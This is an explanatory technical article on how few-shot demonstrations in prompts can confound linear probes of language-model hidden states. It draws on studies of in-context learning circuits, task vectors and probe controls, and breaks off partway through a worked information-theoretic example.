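# Few-shot prompts as a confound in probing studies: zero-shot controls and attribution to the target text

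## Reading a property of a text from a model's hidden states

Probing is a way to find out what information a language model's internal computations carry. A researcher runs texts through a trained model, records the vectors of numbers it produces along the way, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a known property of each text from those vectors. The model stays unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, dates the method to about 2015, when researchers tried to recover grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The targets have since become more ambitious. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, probed for whether a sentence is grammatical, and Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, for whether a cancer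 patient would die within 90 days of leaving hospital.

In many experiments, the prompt includes worked examples before the target text, which is the text of interest. These demonstrations, usually other texts with their labels, show the model the task. They also affect the hidden states, so a probe that predicts the property well may do so partly because of them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

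A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier in the text.

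A hidden state is a model's vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt yields 1,600 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers.

The models discussed here use causal attention, so in a prompt of tokens x₁, …, x_T, the hidden state at position t depends only on x₁, …, x_t (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). A question placed after a text therefore cannot change the hidden states of the text's tokens, but anything placed before the text can. Only the hidden state at the last token can depend on the whole prompt.

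Many studies probe the last token for this reason. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for the choice. The last token's hidden state "summarizes the whole prompt", and at the top layer it is one linear step away from the model's scores for the first token of its answer. In a few-shot prompt, that summary also covers the demonstrations.

### Training and testing a probe

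The researcher first picks a layer and a readout position, the token whose hidden state the probe will receive. Each labelled text then contributes one pair: a hidden state h and a label y, say 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The commonest probe is logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the known labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe is linear because it can combine the numbers in h only as a weighted sum.

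Wang and colleagues used 50,000 ordinary sentences as their grammatical examples and made a damaged version of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens. They fed each sentence to the model by itself and read the hidden state at its last token, generally a punctuation mark. They trained a probe for each layer, chose the best layer using held-out sentences, and tested its probe on published benchmarks of human grammaticality judgments.

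A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set by accident, so it has to be tested on held-out data. Near-duplicate texts also have to stay on the same side of the split. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used eight types of story. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, so that it could not rely on a familiar plot.

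Many studies report the result as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three positive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative texts score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive text scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

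Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", so the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. When Zhan and colleagues added five similar patients as examples before the target patient's discharge summary, the accuracy of the model's own answers rose from 75.1% to 82.8%, but their mean AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.818. Without examples, the model had predicted death far too often. The examples made it predict death less often, which helps accuracy when only 16% of patients die, but they also worsened its ranking of patients.

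### One text in three prompts

Take a restaurant review as the target text and its sentiment as the property. A researcher could give it to the model in any of these forms, with the arrow marking the readout position:

```
BARE TEXT

The soup arrived cold and nobody apologised.  <-- final full stop

ZERO-SHOT PROMPT

Review: The soup arrived cold and nobody apologised.
Is this review positive or negative? It is  <-- the word "is"

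FEW-SHOT PROMPT

Review: We loved every dish.
Is this review positive or negative? It is positive.

Review: The waiter forgot our order twice.
Is this review positive or negative? It is negative.

Review: The soup arrived cold and nobody apologised.
Is this review positive or negative? It is  <-- the last "is"
```

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) defined the few-shot setting as giving the model a few demonstrations at the time of use, without changing its weights. One-shot means one demonstration, and zero-shot means none. A zero-shot prompt still contains an instruction, so it is more than the bare text.

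In the bare text, the state at the readout position depends only on the review. In the zero-shot prompt, it also depends on the fixed wording around the review. The few-shot prompt adds two other reviews and their labels, which affect the state too. Moving the readout position back to the full stop after "apologised" would remove the influence of the question that follows, but not that of the demonstrations, because they come earlier and causal attention lets every token of the target text attend to them.

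Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, probed a ChatGPT model for harassment, violence, wrong factual answers and film-review sentiment. They gave the model each passage alone, with a question after it, or with the task stated both before and after it. Adding the question improved the probes, especially when training labels were scarce. Also stating the task before the passage, which let the passage's own hidden states depend on the task, improved them only slightly more.

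### Why researchers put demonstrations in probing prompts

One reason to use few-shot prompts is that a base model, trained only to continue text, may not treat a question as something to answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people got early models to do other tasks by showing them several examples followed by an unfinished one. This practice became standard in evaluation. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, calls demonstrations an "effective and universal way to convey a task" and specifies five for each task. Probing doesn't require the model to answer, so this reason applies to it only indirectly. Demonstrations may still make the property easier to decode. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models encode an input text even without demonstrations, but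 more strongly with them.

The case for few-shot prompts is even weaker for models that already follow instructions. Tillman and Mossing added 1 to 32 labelled examples before their passages, and the model's own answers did not improve. On harassment and violence, the answers tended to get worse as the number of examples grew.

The other reason is to compare the probe's score with the score of the model's own answers. Much of the interest in probing comes from claims that a model's hidden states hold more than its answers reveal, and those claims depend on this comparison. If the answers come from a few-shot prompt, it seems only fair to probe the same prompt.

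Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They used a one-shot prompt to get the model's own answer, since the model "has not been trained for the task", but removed the demonstration for the probe "to better isolate the model's intrinsic encoding". Mistral-7B answered correctly 50% of the time, which is chance, while the probe reached 96.44%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 70% and 98.88%.

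The probed prompt contained no demonstration, so a demonstration cannot have helped the probe here. However, the two scores come from different prompts, and the gap between them may partly reflect how the demonstration in the other prompt affected the answers. There is some evidence of this, as Yuchi and colleagues report that Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B nearly always named the second number and superficially imitated the example.

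Zhan and colleagues also probed a zero-shot prompt and compared the probe with the model's answers to that same prompt. The probe did slightly better, with a mean AUROC of 0.868 against 0.858 for the answers. Its lead was larger over the answers given after five similar patients (0.818), mostly because those examples made the answers worse.

### From a good score to a claim about the text

What does a high score show? On the usual reading, as Belinkov describes it, a probe's success means that the model has picked up information bearing on the property. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, who trained probes for concepts such as ambition and envy, likewise write that reasonable accuracy "suggests that the property is encoded" in the model. Put as an argument, it runs: the probe predicts the label from the state, so the model encodes that property of the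 text. (Whether the model goes on to use the property in producing its answer is a separate matter, which a probe cannot settle.)

When the prompt contains only the target text, a property read from the hidden state can be attributed to that text. The state depends only on the text and the model's weights, and the weights are the same for every text, so any difference between the states for positive and negative reviews must come from the reviews. With a few-shot prompt, the state depends on the demonstrations D as well as the target text x, so this argument can fail in two different ways.

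The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt may differ from one target text to the next. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, for example, the demonstrations were the target patient's five nearest neighbours in a library of past cases, and the model's answers varied with the number of deaths among them. A probe on those few-shot states could learn to read off that number. If similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, the probe would score above chance even if the states held nothing from the target patient's own notes. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by probing the zero-shot prompt.

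If every target text follows the same demonstrations, the demonstrations cannot distinguish one review from another, so the label information must come from the target text. But the model may extract that information only because the demonstrations present sentiment classification as the task. The probe then shows what the model encodes about a review that follows two labelled reviews, which is a narrower finding than "the model encodes the sentiment of a review".

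*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in standard models of this type, different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states, and found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. The same review will therefore almost surely produce different states after two different sets of demonstrations. The theorem does not establish whether this difference affects a probe's predictions, which has to be tested experimentally.

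### Control tasks and selectivity

An older objection to probing is that if the hidden state preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe's success is then weak evidence of what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and offered a way to measure the problem.

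Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word got which tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but had a far greater capacity to memorise, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe.

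Belinkov points out that this design suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. Studies of longer texts often shuffle the labels instead. Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised the labels in their training and validation data, then tested the resulting probe on the true labels. They argue that a sharp drop in accuracy means the original probe relied on a meaningful link between states and labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes further and takes high selectivity to indicate that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

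With a few-shot prompt, even that stronger interpretation doesn't establish which part of the prompt the information came from. This is because shuffling breaks the link between the label and the entire state, regardless of which part of the prompt produced it. The hypothetical figures below describe three experiments in which a few-shot probe reaches an AUROC of 0.90 for different reasons.

| Source of the label information | True labels | Shuffled labels | Selectivity |
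|---|---|---|---|
| The target text, with or without demonstrations | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The demonstrations only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The target text, but only when demonstrations precede it | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The rows agree because the control shuffles the probe's training labels without changing the prompt. The hidden states, including what the demonstrations contribute to them, are the same before and after the shuffle, and a probe trained on random labels falls to chance in all three cases.

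A more careful shuffle can catch the second case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with position. States early in a chain of reasoning had a higher success rate than later ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The control probe can still use position, so the real probe has to use something more to outscore it. All 50 probes at the layers under study outscored their controls, with a mean AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

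For retrieved patients, the equivalent control would shuffle outcomes only among targets whose examples show the same number of deaths. A probe that only counts those deaths would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the true ones, so its selectivity would drop to about zero. This control doesn't help in the third case, where all target texts share the same demonstrations, because they form a single group and shuffling within it is the same as the ordinary shuffle.

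Noël (2026) writes in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that the literature on control tasks deals with the capacity of the probe, and that the effect of the wrapper, the wording researchers put around a text, "lies outside it entirely". Few-shot demonstrations are also a wrapper, and a large one. Measuring their effect requires changing the prompt and recomputing the hidden states.

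## How demonstrations change the hidden states of the text that follows

Demonstrations change the hidden states of the target text in two ways. They push the text to a later position in the prompt, and attention carries information from them to the tokens that follow. Most of the research concerns attention.

Each layer has several attention heads, which perform the attention operation in parallel with different weights. From each token's hidden state, a head computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The token at position t then gives each position j, up to and including its own, the weight

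α_tj = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_{i ≤ t} exp(q_t · k_i / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results and, after a linear map, adds the sum to the hidden state at position t. The match between a demonstration token's key and a later token's query decides how much the demonstration token contributes, and its value decides what it contributes.

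### Label tokens carry the demonstrations

Suppose a demonstration consists of a review followed by "It is positive." The label token, "positive", comes after the review, so it can attend to it. Several studies have found that label tokens gather much of the information the model later uses from the demonstrations.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied the role of label words in demonstrations using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with one demonstration per class. When they stopped the label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the models' answers changed substantially. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen non-label words, made little difference. In the deeper layers, the final token's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. This suggests that label words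 gather information in early layers and the final token draws on it in later ones, although the evidence for the second step is only correlational.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides causal evidence from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Gao and Gao paired sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model could learn only from the demonstrations which label went with which class. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, copied selected internal vectors from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed.

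Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reverses the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao produced 86% of that effect by copying only the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21–29. They also replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class and kept its label. This lowered the log ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's by 2.87, and copying only the attention keys at the label tokens accounted for 2.35 of that. Using a different sentence of the same class changed the log ratio by only 0.08. The label token's value therefore holds the label, and its key holds the class of the sentence before it.

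About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class into the label token. In the upper layers, about 90 heads compare the class of the target text with the stored keys and copy the matching labels to the final token. Around 60% of the effect of changing a class passed through these 90 heads. By the upper layers, a probe at the final token can therefore pick up "foo" or "bar", whose link to the classes could only have come from the demonstrations.

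### A circuit with three operations

Cho, Kato and colleagues combined these findings into a fuller account in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models on six sentence-classification datasets, usually with four demonstrations. In their prompts, each label immediately follows a "forerunner" token, such as the colon in "Label:". The prompt ends with the target text's forerunner token, where the model has to predict the label.

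The account has three operations, which they call text encoding, merging, and retrieval and copying.

Text encoding builds a representation of each input text at its forerunner token. To measure the quality of these representations, Cho and colleagues checked whether texts had the same nearest neighbours in the model's hidden states as in the output of BGE M3, a model built to represent whole sentences. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, this agreement rose over roughly the first 28 layers and then stayed high. It was also higher with more demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the model encoded texts less well when their wording was hard for it to predict, but this relationship disappeared with eight demonstrations.

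During merging, attention heads copy the representation at a demonstration's forerunner token to its label token, where it is combined with the label's meaning. The heads did this equally for correct and incorrect labels, so a mislabelled review's content is still copied but is combined with the wrong label.

At the final token, attention heads compare the target text's representation with those stored at the label tokens, then copy label information from the most similar ones. The comparison is unreliable in many heads, since more than half of those that attended strongly to label tokens did not favour the tokens with the correct label.

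To test the account, Cho and colleagues cut the attention connections for each operation in Llama 3 8B. Its accuracy was 68.55% with four demonstrations and 50.65% with none, while random guessing gave 32.50%. Cutting the connections in every layer had these effects:

| Connection cut | Operation | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration texts to their forerunner tokens | Text encoding | 30.60 |
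| Target text to the final token | Text encoding | 28.38 |
| Demonstrations' forerunner tokens to their label tokens | Merging | 3.42 |
| Label tokens to the final token | Retrieval and copying | 10.22 |

Cutting an equal number of randomly chosen connections lowered performance by at most 1.61 points. Text encoding matters most. The small loss from cutting the merging connections is surprising if label tokens are the main carriers, but label tokens may receive class information by another route. The heads that Gao and Gao identified attend directly to the words of the sentence, so a label token can receive this information without the forerunner token.

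The last row is more important for probing. When the label tokens were cut off from the final token, accuracy was still 58.33%, nearly 8 points above the zero-shot level, so the demonstrations must also help in other ways. The final token may attend to the demonstrations' forerunner tokens, where the model has already computed the earlier answers, or the demonstrations may improve the encoding of the target text.

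*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, it was largely enough on some tasks for each demonstration to pass its information separately to the final token. Other tasks required later demonstrations to take in information from earlier ones, particularly the one immediately before.

### The target text and the final token

Text encoding is the only one of the three operations that builds a representation of the target text. Merging happens inside the demonstrations, and retrieval adds label information at the final token. A probe at the final token can therefore receive both an encoding of the target text, strengthened by the demonstrations, and an answer the model produced by comparing the text with labelled examples.

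The mixture depends on the layer. Cho and colleagues classified texts by the final token's state in Llama 3 70B, assigning each text to the class with the nearest average state. This classifier was 84.27% accurate at layer 34 and 83.24% at the last layer, while the model's own answers were 66.19% accurate. The later layers, where most of the retrieval happens, therefore did not improve the classifier's accuracy. This is good evidence that a probe can score well without the copied labels. However, the layer-34 states also came from prompts with demonstrations, so the result does not show how much of the encoding would remain without them.

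A probe at the full stop after "apologised" avoids the label copying that these studies measured at the end of the prompt, but the demonstrations still influence the hidden states of the target text.

Some studies instead pool the states of many tokens into one vector, which can bring in the examples' content more directly. Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B short puzzles about people and activities, such as working out what Oliver is doing if he is doing the same as Patricia. They took the largest value in each dimension across tokens and trained a logistic probe to predict the correct activity. Adding a solved example improved the probe when the puzzle included distracting activities. When the puzzle mentioned only one activity, the example introduced a second, which made the probe's task harder.

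In another experiment, Yousefi and colleagues gave the models between two and eight points on a line and asked for the next one. A probe predicted the slope better as the number of points increased. Here the demonstrations define the property being probed. The target is a single x-coordinate, which has no slope, so the probe must be using information from the demonstrations.

### One vector in place of the demonstrations

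If demonstrations work by adding information to later hidden states, we should be able to remove the demonstrations and add that information by hand. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tried this on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained pairs like "Apple → Red", followed by a new word and an arrow.

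In "In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors," Hendel et al. (2023) ran a model on demonstrations written as "input → output," with a dummy word as the last input. They saved the hidden state of the final arrow at a middle layer and called it the task vector. They then ran the model on a different word without demonstrations and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the task vector. The model kept about 80–90% of its few-shot accuracy. Without the vector or any demonstrations, its accuracy was 10–20%.

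The vector could even override demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of turning verbs into the past tense, but inserted the vector for turning them into "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So one hidden state at the final token can specify the task almost completely, whatever the target word is.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) built a similar vector from the outputs of selected attention heads. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) describes how to do this for Llama2-7B by averaging the output of each of 100 chosen heads at the last token over a pool of eight-shot prompts, then summing the averages. Adding a function vector to the hidden states of a zero-shot prompt can make the model perform the task, but adding it in a late layer has almost no effect. This suggests that the vector works by changing how later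 layers process the target text.

How do separate demonstrations combine into one vector? *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested the same idea for function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. They computed a vector v_i for each demonstration by letting the final token attend only to that demonstration and the target. They then fitted

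v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n,

where v is the function vector for the full prompt and each weight w_i depends on the demonstration's place in the order, not on the particular prompt. On average, the fitted and actual vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Replacing one demonstration therefore mostly replaces one term of the sum. It also changes the other terms somewhat, because later demonstrations attend to earlier ones. When some examples fitted several possible tasks, this made the heads concentrate more on the examples that fitted only one.

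Most of these tasks involve single words, while probing studies more often use sentences or longer texts. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine text-classification datasets, usually with five demonstrations per class. They ran each demonstration through the model separately and, at its last token, recorded the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network (which processes each token by itself) in every layer. They averaged these outputs over the demonstrations to get a context vector.

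In an ordinary layer l, the model adds an attention output a_l and a feed-forward output m_l to the state r_(l−1). Li and colleagues ran the target text without demonstrations and replaced this step with

r_l = r_(l−1) + (λ_a ā_l + β_a a_l) + (λ_m m̄_l + β_m m_l),

where ā_l and m̄_l are the averages over the demonstrations, and the λ and β coefficients set the mixture separately for each layer. Setting λ to 0 and β to 1 gives back the ordinary zero-shot computation. By default, they did this at every token, so the context vector changed the states of the target text itself as well as the final token.

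Llama2-7B's mean accuracy was 58.13% without demonstrations, 76.37% with them and 75.12% with the context vector. The context vector thus recovered 93% of the gain from demonstrations (17.0 of 18.2 points). A task vector recovered 44%, reaching 66.16% accuracy. Replacing the context vector with random noise reduced accuracy to 34.61%.

The 93% figure is somewhat inflated by Subj, a dataset about whether sentences are subjective, on which the context vector scored 73.84% and ordinary demonstrations scored 52.56%. Without Subj, the recovered share is about 80%. Li and colleagues also tuned the coefficients (128 for this model) on the labelled demonstrations, and some of the gain may come from this training. Even so, most of the benefit of demonstrations remains when the target text cannot attend to them.

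These results have a consequence for linear probes. Suppose that demonstrations did nothing except add the same vector v to every target text's state at the readout layer. The probe's score before the final σ would become

w · (h + v) + b = w · h + (w · v + b).

If demonstrations added the same vector v to every target text's hidden state at the probed layer, all of a linear probe's scores would move by the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC would not change, although a fixed cut-off between "yes" and "no" could become wrong. Demonstrations can change the AUROC only if they affect some target texts differently from others. A vector added in an earlier layer can do this, because later layers can transform it differently for each text. Demonstrations that vary between target texts can also do this, because each text then receives a different v.

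### Working out an answer and putting it into words

Demonstrations also show which words the model should answer with. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) proposed that a model first works out an answer (inference) and then translates it into the label words from the demonstrations (verbalization). In their main task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

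They prepared two prompts with different target texts. The first prompt's demonstrations used the labels "true" and "false", while the second's used "cat" for true and "dog" for false. They chose cases where the model would answer "true" to the first and "dog" to the second, then copied the final token's state from the first run into the second at a single layer. If that state held an answer that the model had not yet converted into a label, the second run should switch to "cat".

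In Gemma-7B, copying the hidden state at layers 1–17 usually left the answer as "dog". At layers 18–20, it produced the predicted switch at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of label words. At later layers, the output was increasingly "true", which was never a label in the second prompt's demonstrations. The copied state seems to have contained an answer by about layer 18 and a particular word for that answer soon afterwards.

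The copied state may have held only the target text, and the second run may have solved the problem again. To check this, Tao and colleagues gave the first run a different task, such as detecting negation, and kept the second run on the original one. The output often followed the first run's task, which would not happen if the state carried only the text. The results varied more between tasks, and Tao and colleagues describe this evidence as weaker.

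They also trained logistic probes on the final token's states from prompts that used "true" and "false" as label words. When they tested the probes on other prompts with the same labels, accuracy rose steadily through the layers. On prompts with other label words, such as "cat" and "dog", the probes did well in layers 15–20 but fell to chance in the last eight layers. The late-layer probes had learned to detect which label word the model was about to output.

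The common practice of choosing the layer with the best held-out score is a problem if all the held-out prompts use the same label words, because it then favours the late layers, where the probe depends most on those words. Middle layers are safer in this respect, but their states still come from a few-shot prompt, so a probe that works with any label words may depend on the demonstrations to specify the task.

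### The same text with 0 and 16 demonstrations

Most of these studies measured the model's answers. Testing the effect on a probe directly means keeping the target text fixed, varying the number of demonstrations and training a probe for each number. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) ran this test with puzzles about hidden maps in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*.

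In the basic version, each of 16 fruits occupies one square of a four-by-four grid. Instead of the grid, the model receives a list of 48 to 80 fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, followed by six example moves such as "lime" to "cucumber". Each move goes two squares in the same direction, and the model has to complete another one. A demonstration is a whole solved puzzle in which the fruits occupy different squares. The zero-shot prompt contains no other puzzles but keeps the six example moves, so it still includes some worked examples.

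The probe tried to recover which fruits were neighbours. For each fruit, Matsutani and colleagues averaged its hidden states over its occurrences in the target puzzle's walk. The probe reduced this average to two numbers, z, which work like map coordinates, and predicted that fruits u and v were neighbours with probability

p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²),

where β is a constant learned in training. They trained it on 500 puzzles and tested it on 300. The table gives mean AUROCs over five training runs for Qwen3-4B, whose last layer is 36.

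| Training prompts | Test prompts | Layer 4 | Layer 20 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 demonstrations | 0 demonstrations | 0.702 | 0.779 | 0.761 |
| 16 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 0 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.656 |
| 16 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations | 0.688 | 0.765 | 0.742 |

Demonstrations changed where the map was in the hidden state. At layer 36, the zero-shot probe's AUROC dropped from 0.761 on zero-shot prompts to 0.656 on 16-shot prompts with the same target puzzles. The directions used by the zero-shot and 16-shot probes had an overlap of only 0.19, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. The overlap between the 16-shot and 32-shot directions was 0.88, so most of the change had happened by 16 demonstrations. Demonstrations did not make the map easier to read from the walk, since a probe trained on 16-shot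 prompts scored slightly lower on them than the zero-shot probe did on zero-shot prompts.

The loss cannot come from demonstrations adding the same vector to every fruit's state, because that vector would cancel in z_u − z_v and leave the predictions unchanged.

The results were different for the fruit names in the six example moves, which Matsutani and colleagues call the instruction. These tokens come after the walk and can attend to it. For each number of demonstrations, Matsutani and colleagues applied the probe trained on the walk to the instruction tokens. In the final layer of four models, the AUROC was higher with demonstrations than without, although the wording of the instruction was the same.

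Because the probe was trained only on the walk, this increase could mean that the instruction tokens encoded more of the map, or that they encoded it in directions closer to those of the walk. In the instruction tokens, the hidden states of neighbouring fruits also moved closer together relative to those of other pairs. This measure requires no probe, so it supports a real change in those tokens. The same measure hardly changed on the walk. Whether demonstrations appear to improve the encoding of the map therefore depends on which tokens the researcher probes.

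Demonstrations also made the models rely more on the map. Matsutani and colleagues removed the map's directions from the walk tokens and measured how much more this damaged the models' answers than removing random directions did. The extra damage was larger with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and significantly so in 12. The answers also improved because, in the basic puzzle, demonstrations taught the models to choose from the three fruits, out of 16, that the example moves and the question don't rule out.

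### What can reach the probed state

A probe on a few-shot prompt can receive the following from the demonstrations, in addition to what it reads from the target text:

- The identity of the task. When Hendel and colleagues converted task vectors for French-to-English translation into the words they most favoured, the list included "English", which never appeared in the prompt. Knowing the task may strengthen the encoding of the relevant property or suppress irrelevant information.

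- The label set and format. These determine how the model words its answer, so they matter most at the final token in late layers. The separation from the answer itself is not always clean. On a news-topic task with four classes, Tao and colleagues' interventions sometimes produced sensible words from neither label set, such as "politics".

- The labels on display, including their frequency and order. The heads that copy labels indiscriminately pass on whichever label is most common. Gao and Gao also found about two dozen heads that counteract the most recent label. Disabling them left the model biased towards that label, so the order of the demonstrations affects the final token even when the model's answer hides it.

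- The content of the examples. Their topics, names and wording can enter the state along with the class, as the second activity did in Yousefi and colleagues' puzzles. Some examples also contribute more than others: where the task was ambiguous, the examples that identified it most clearly received more attention.

- The change in position and length. Cho and colleagues found that the hidden states for the same text were more alike when it appeared at nearby positions in the prompt than at distant ones. In their comparison, a later position also meant more demonstrations, so separating the two requires a control that changes the length alone.

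## When demonstrations confound a probe

Demonstrations confound a probe when they give it another way to predict the label, because a high score then no longer shows that the model detected the property in the target text. Demonstrations can also change a hidden state a great deal without giving the probe another way to predict the label, and the score can then be interpreted as usual. Whether they confound the probe depends mainly on how the researcher chose them.

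### The limit on label information

Let X be the target text, D the demonstrations, Y the target text's label and H the hidden state given to the probe. The mutual information I(Y;H) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing H. For a binary label that is positive half the time, it ranges from 0 bits, when H gives no information about Y, to 1 bit, when H determines Y.

The model computes H from X and D, together with wording that never changes. Processing data cannot add information about Y (the data processing inequality), so

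I(Y;H) ≤ I(Y;X,D) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;D|X).

I(Y;X,D) is the information that the target text X and the demonstrations D together carry about the target's label Y. It is the sum of I(Y;X), the information in the target text alone, and I(Y;D|X), the information the demonstrations add once the target text is known.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that probing should estimate mutual information. They derived this limit for the case without demonstrations, where a sentence's hidden states cannot hold more label information than the sentence itself. With demonstrations, the guarantee holds only if I(Y;D|X) is zero. If it is positive, the state may hold label information that the target text lacks.

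### Four ways of choosing demonstrations

The simplest choice is to use one fixed set of demonstrations for all target texts. D is then a constant, so it provides no information about Y, and I(Y;D|X) = 0.

A researcher can also draw a new random set of demonstrations for each target text. Some prompts will then happen to show more positive labels than others, but the draw doesn't depend on X or Y, so I(Y;D|X) is again zero. The variation can still add noise to the states and make the label harder to decode.

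Both results assume that the labelling rule is the same in every prompt. Gao and Gao used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Suppose a researcher swapped the meanings of those labels at random from one prompt to the next and trained a probe to predict the correct label word. Determining that word would require the demonstrations as well as the target text, so I(Y;D|X) would be a full bit, even with randomly drawn demonstrations.

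Retrieval selects the examples most similar to the target text. Similar texts often have the same label, so the retrieved labels tend to predict Y. But if the retriever uses only the text in the prompt and searches a fixed library, X determines D, so D adds nothing to a complete knowledge of X and I(Y;D|X) is zero. The term can be positive if the retriever uses something that the prompt leaves out, such as the author's name or the rest of a long document. For example, Zhan and colleagues' retriever used the full discharge summary, while the prompt contained at most 3,000 tokens of it.

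Finally, the choice of demonstrations can depend on the label itself. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tests whether models' answers follow the demonstrations, using some prompts in which all eight demonstrations carry the label opposite to the correct answer. A probe trained on such prompts for both classes could score 100% by detecting the demonstrations' label and predicting the other one.

Researchers can also accidentally let the context vary with the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for whether a problem called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. As is common in such studies, each type of problem came from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32, but so was a probe trained to identify the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the parts of the hidden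 states that were predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

The conclusion that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks goes further than the evidence allows. Each benchmark supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the benchmark's identity also removes any linear trace of the reasoning type. Accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model encoded the reasoning type. The same problem would arise in a few-shot study that gave each class its own demonstrations, and no later adjustment to the hidden states could solve it.

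### A worked example

Suppose a retriever searches with full documents, but the prompt shows only an excerpt of the target document that carries no information about its label. The label is positive half the time. Each of five retrieved examples has the same label as the target with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority label among them is correct if at least three of the five match, which has probability

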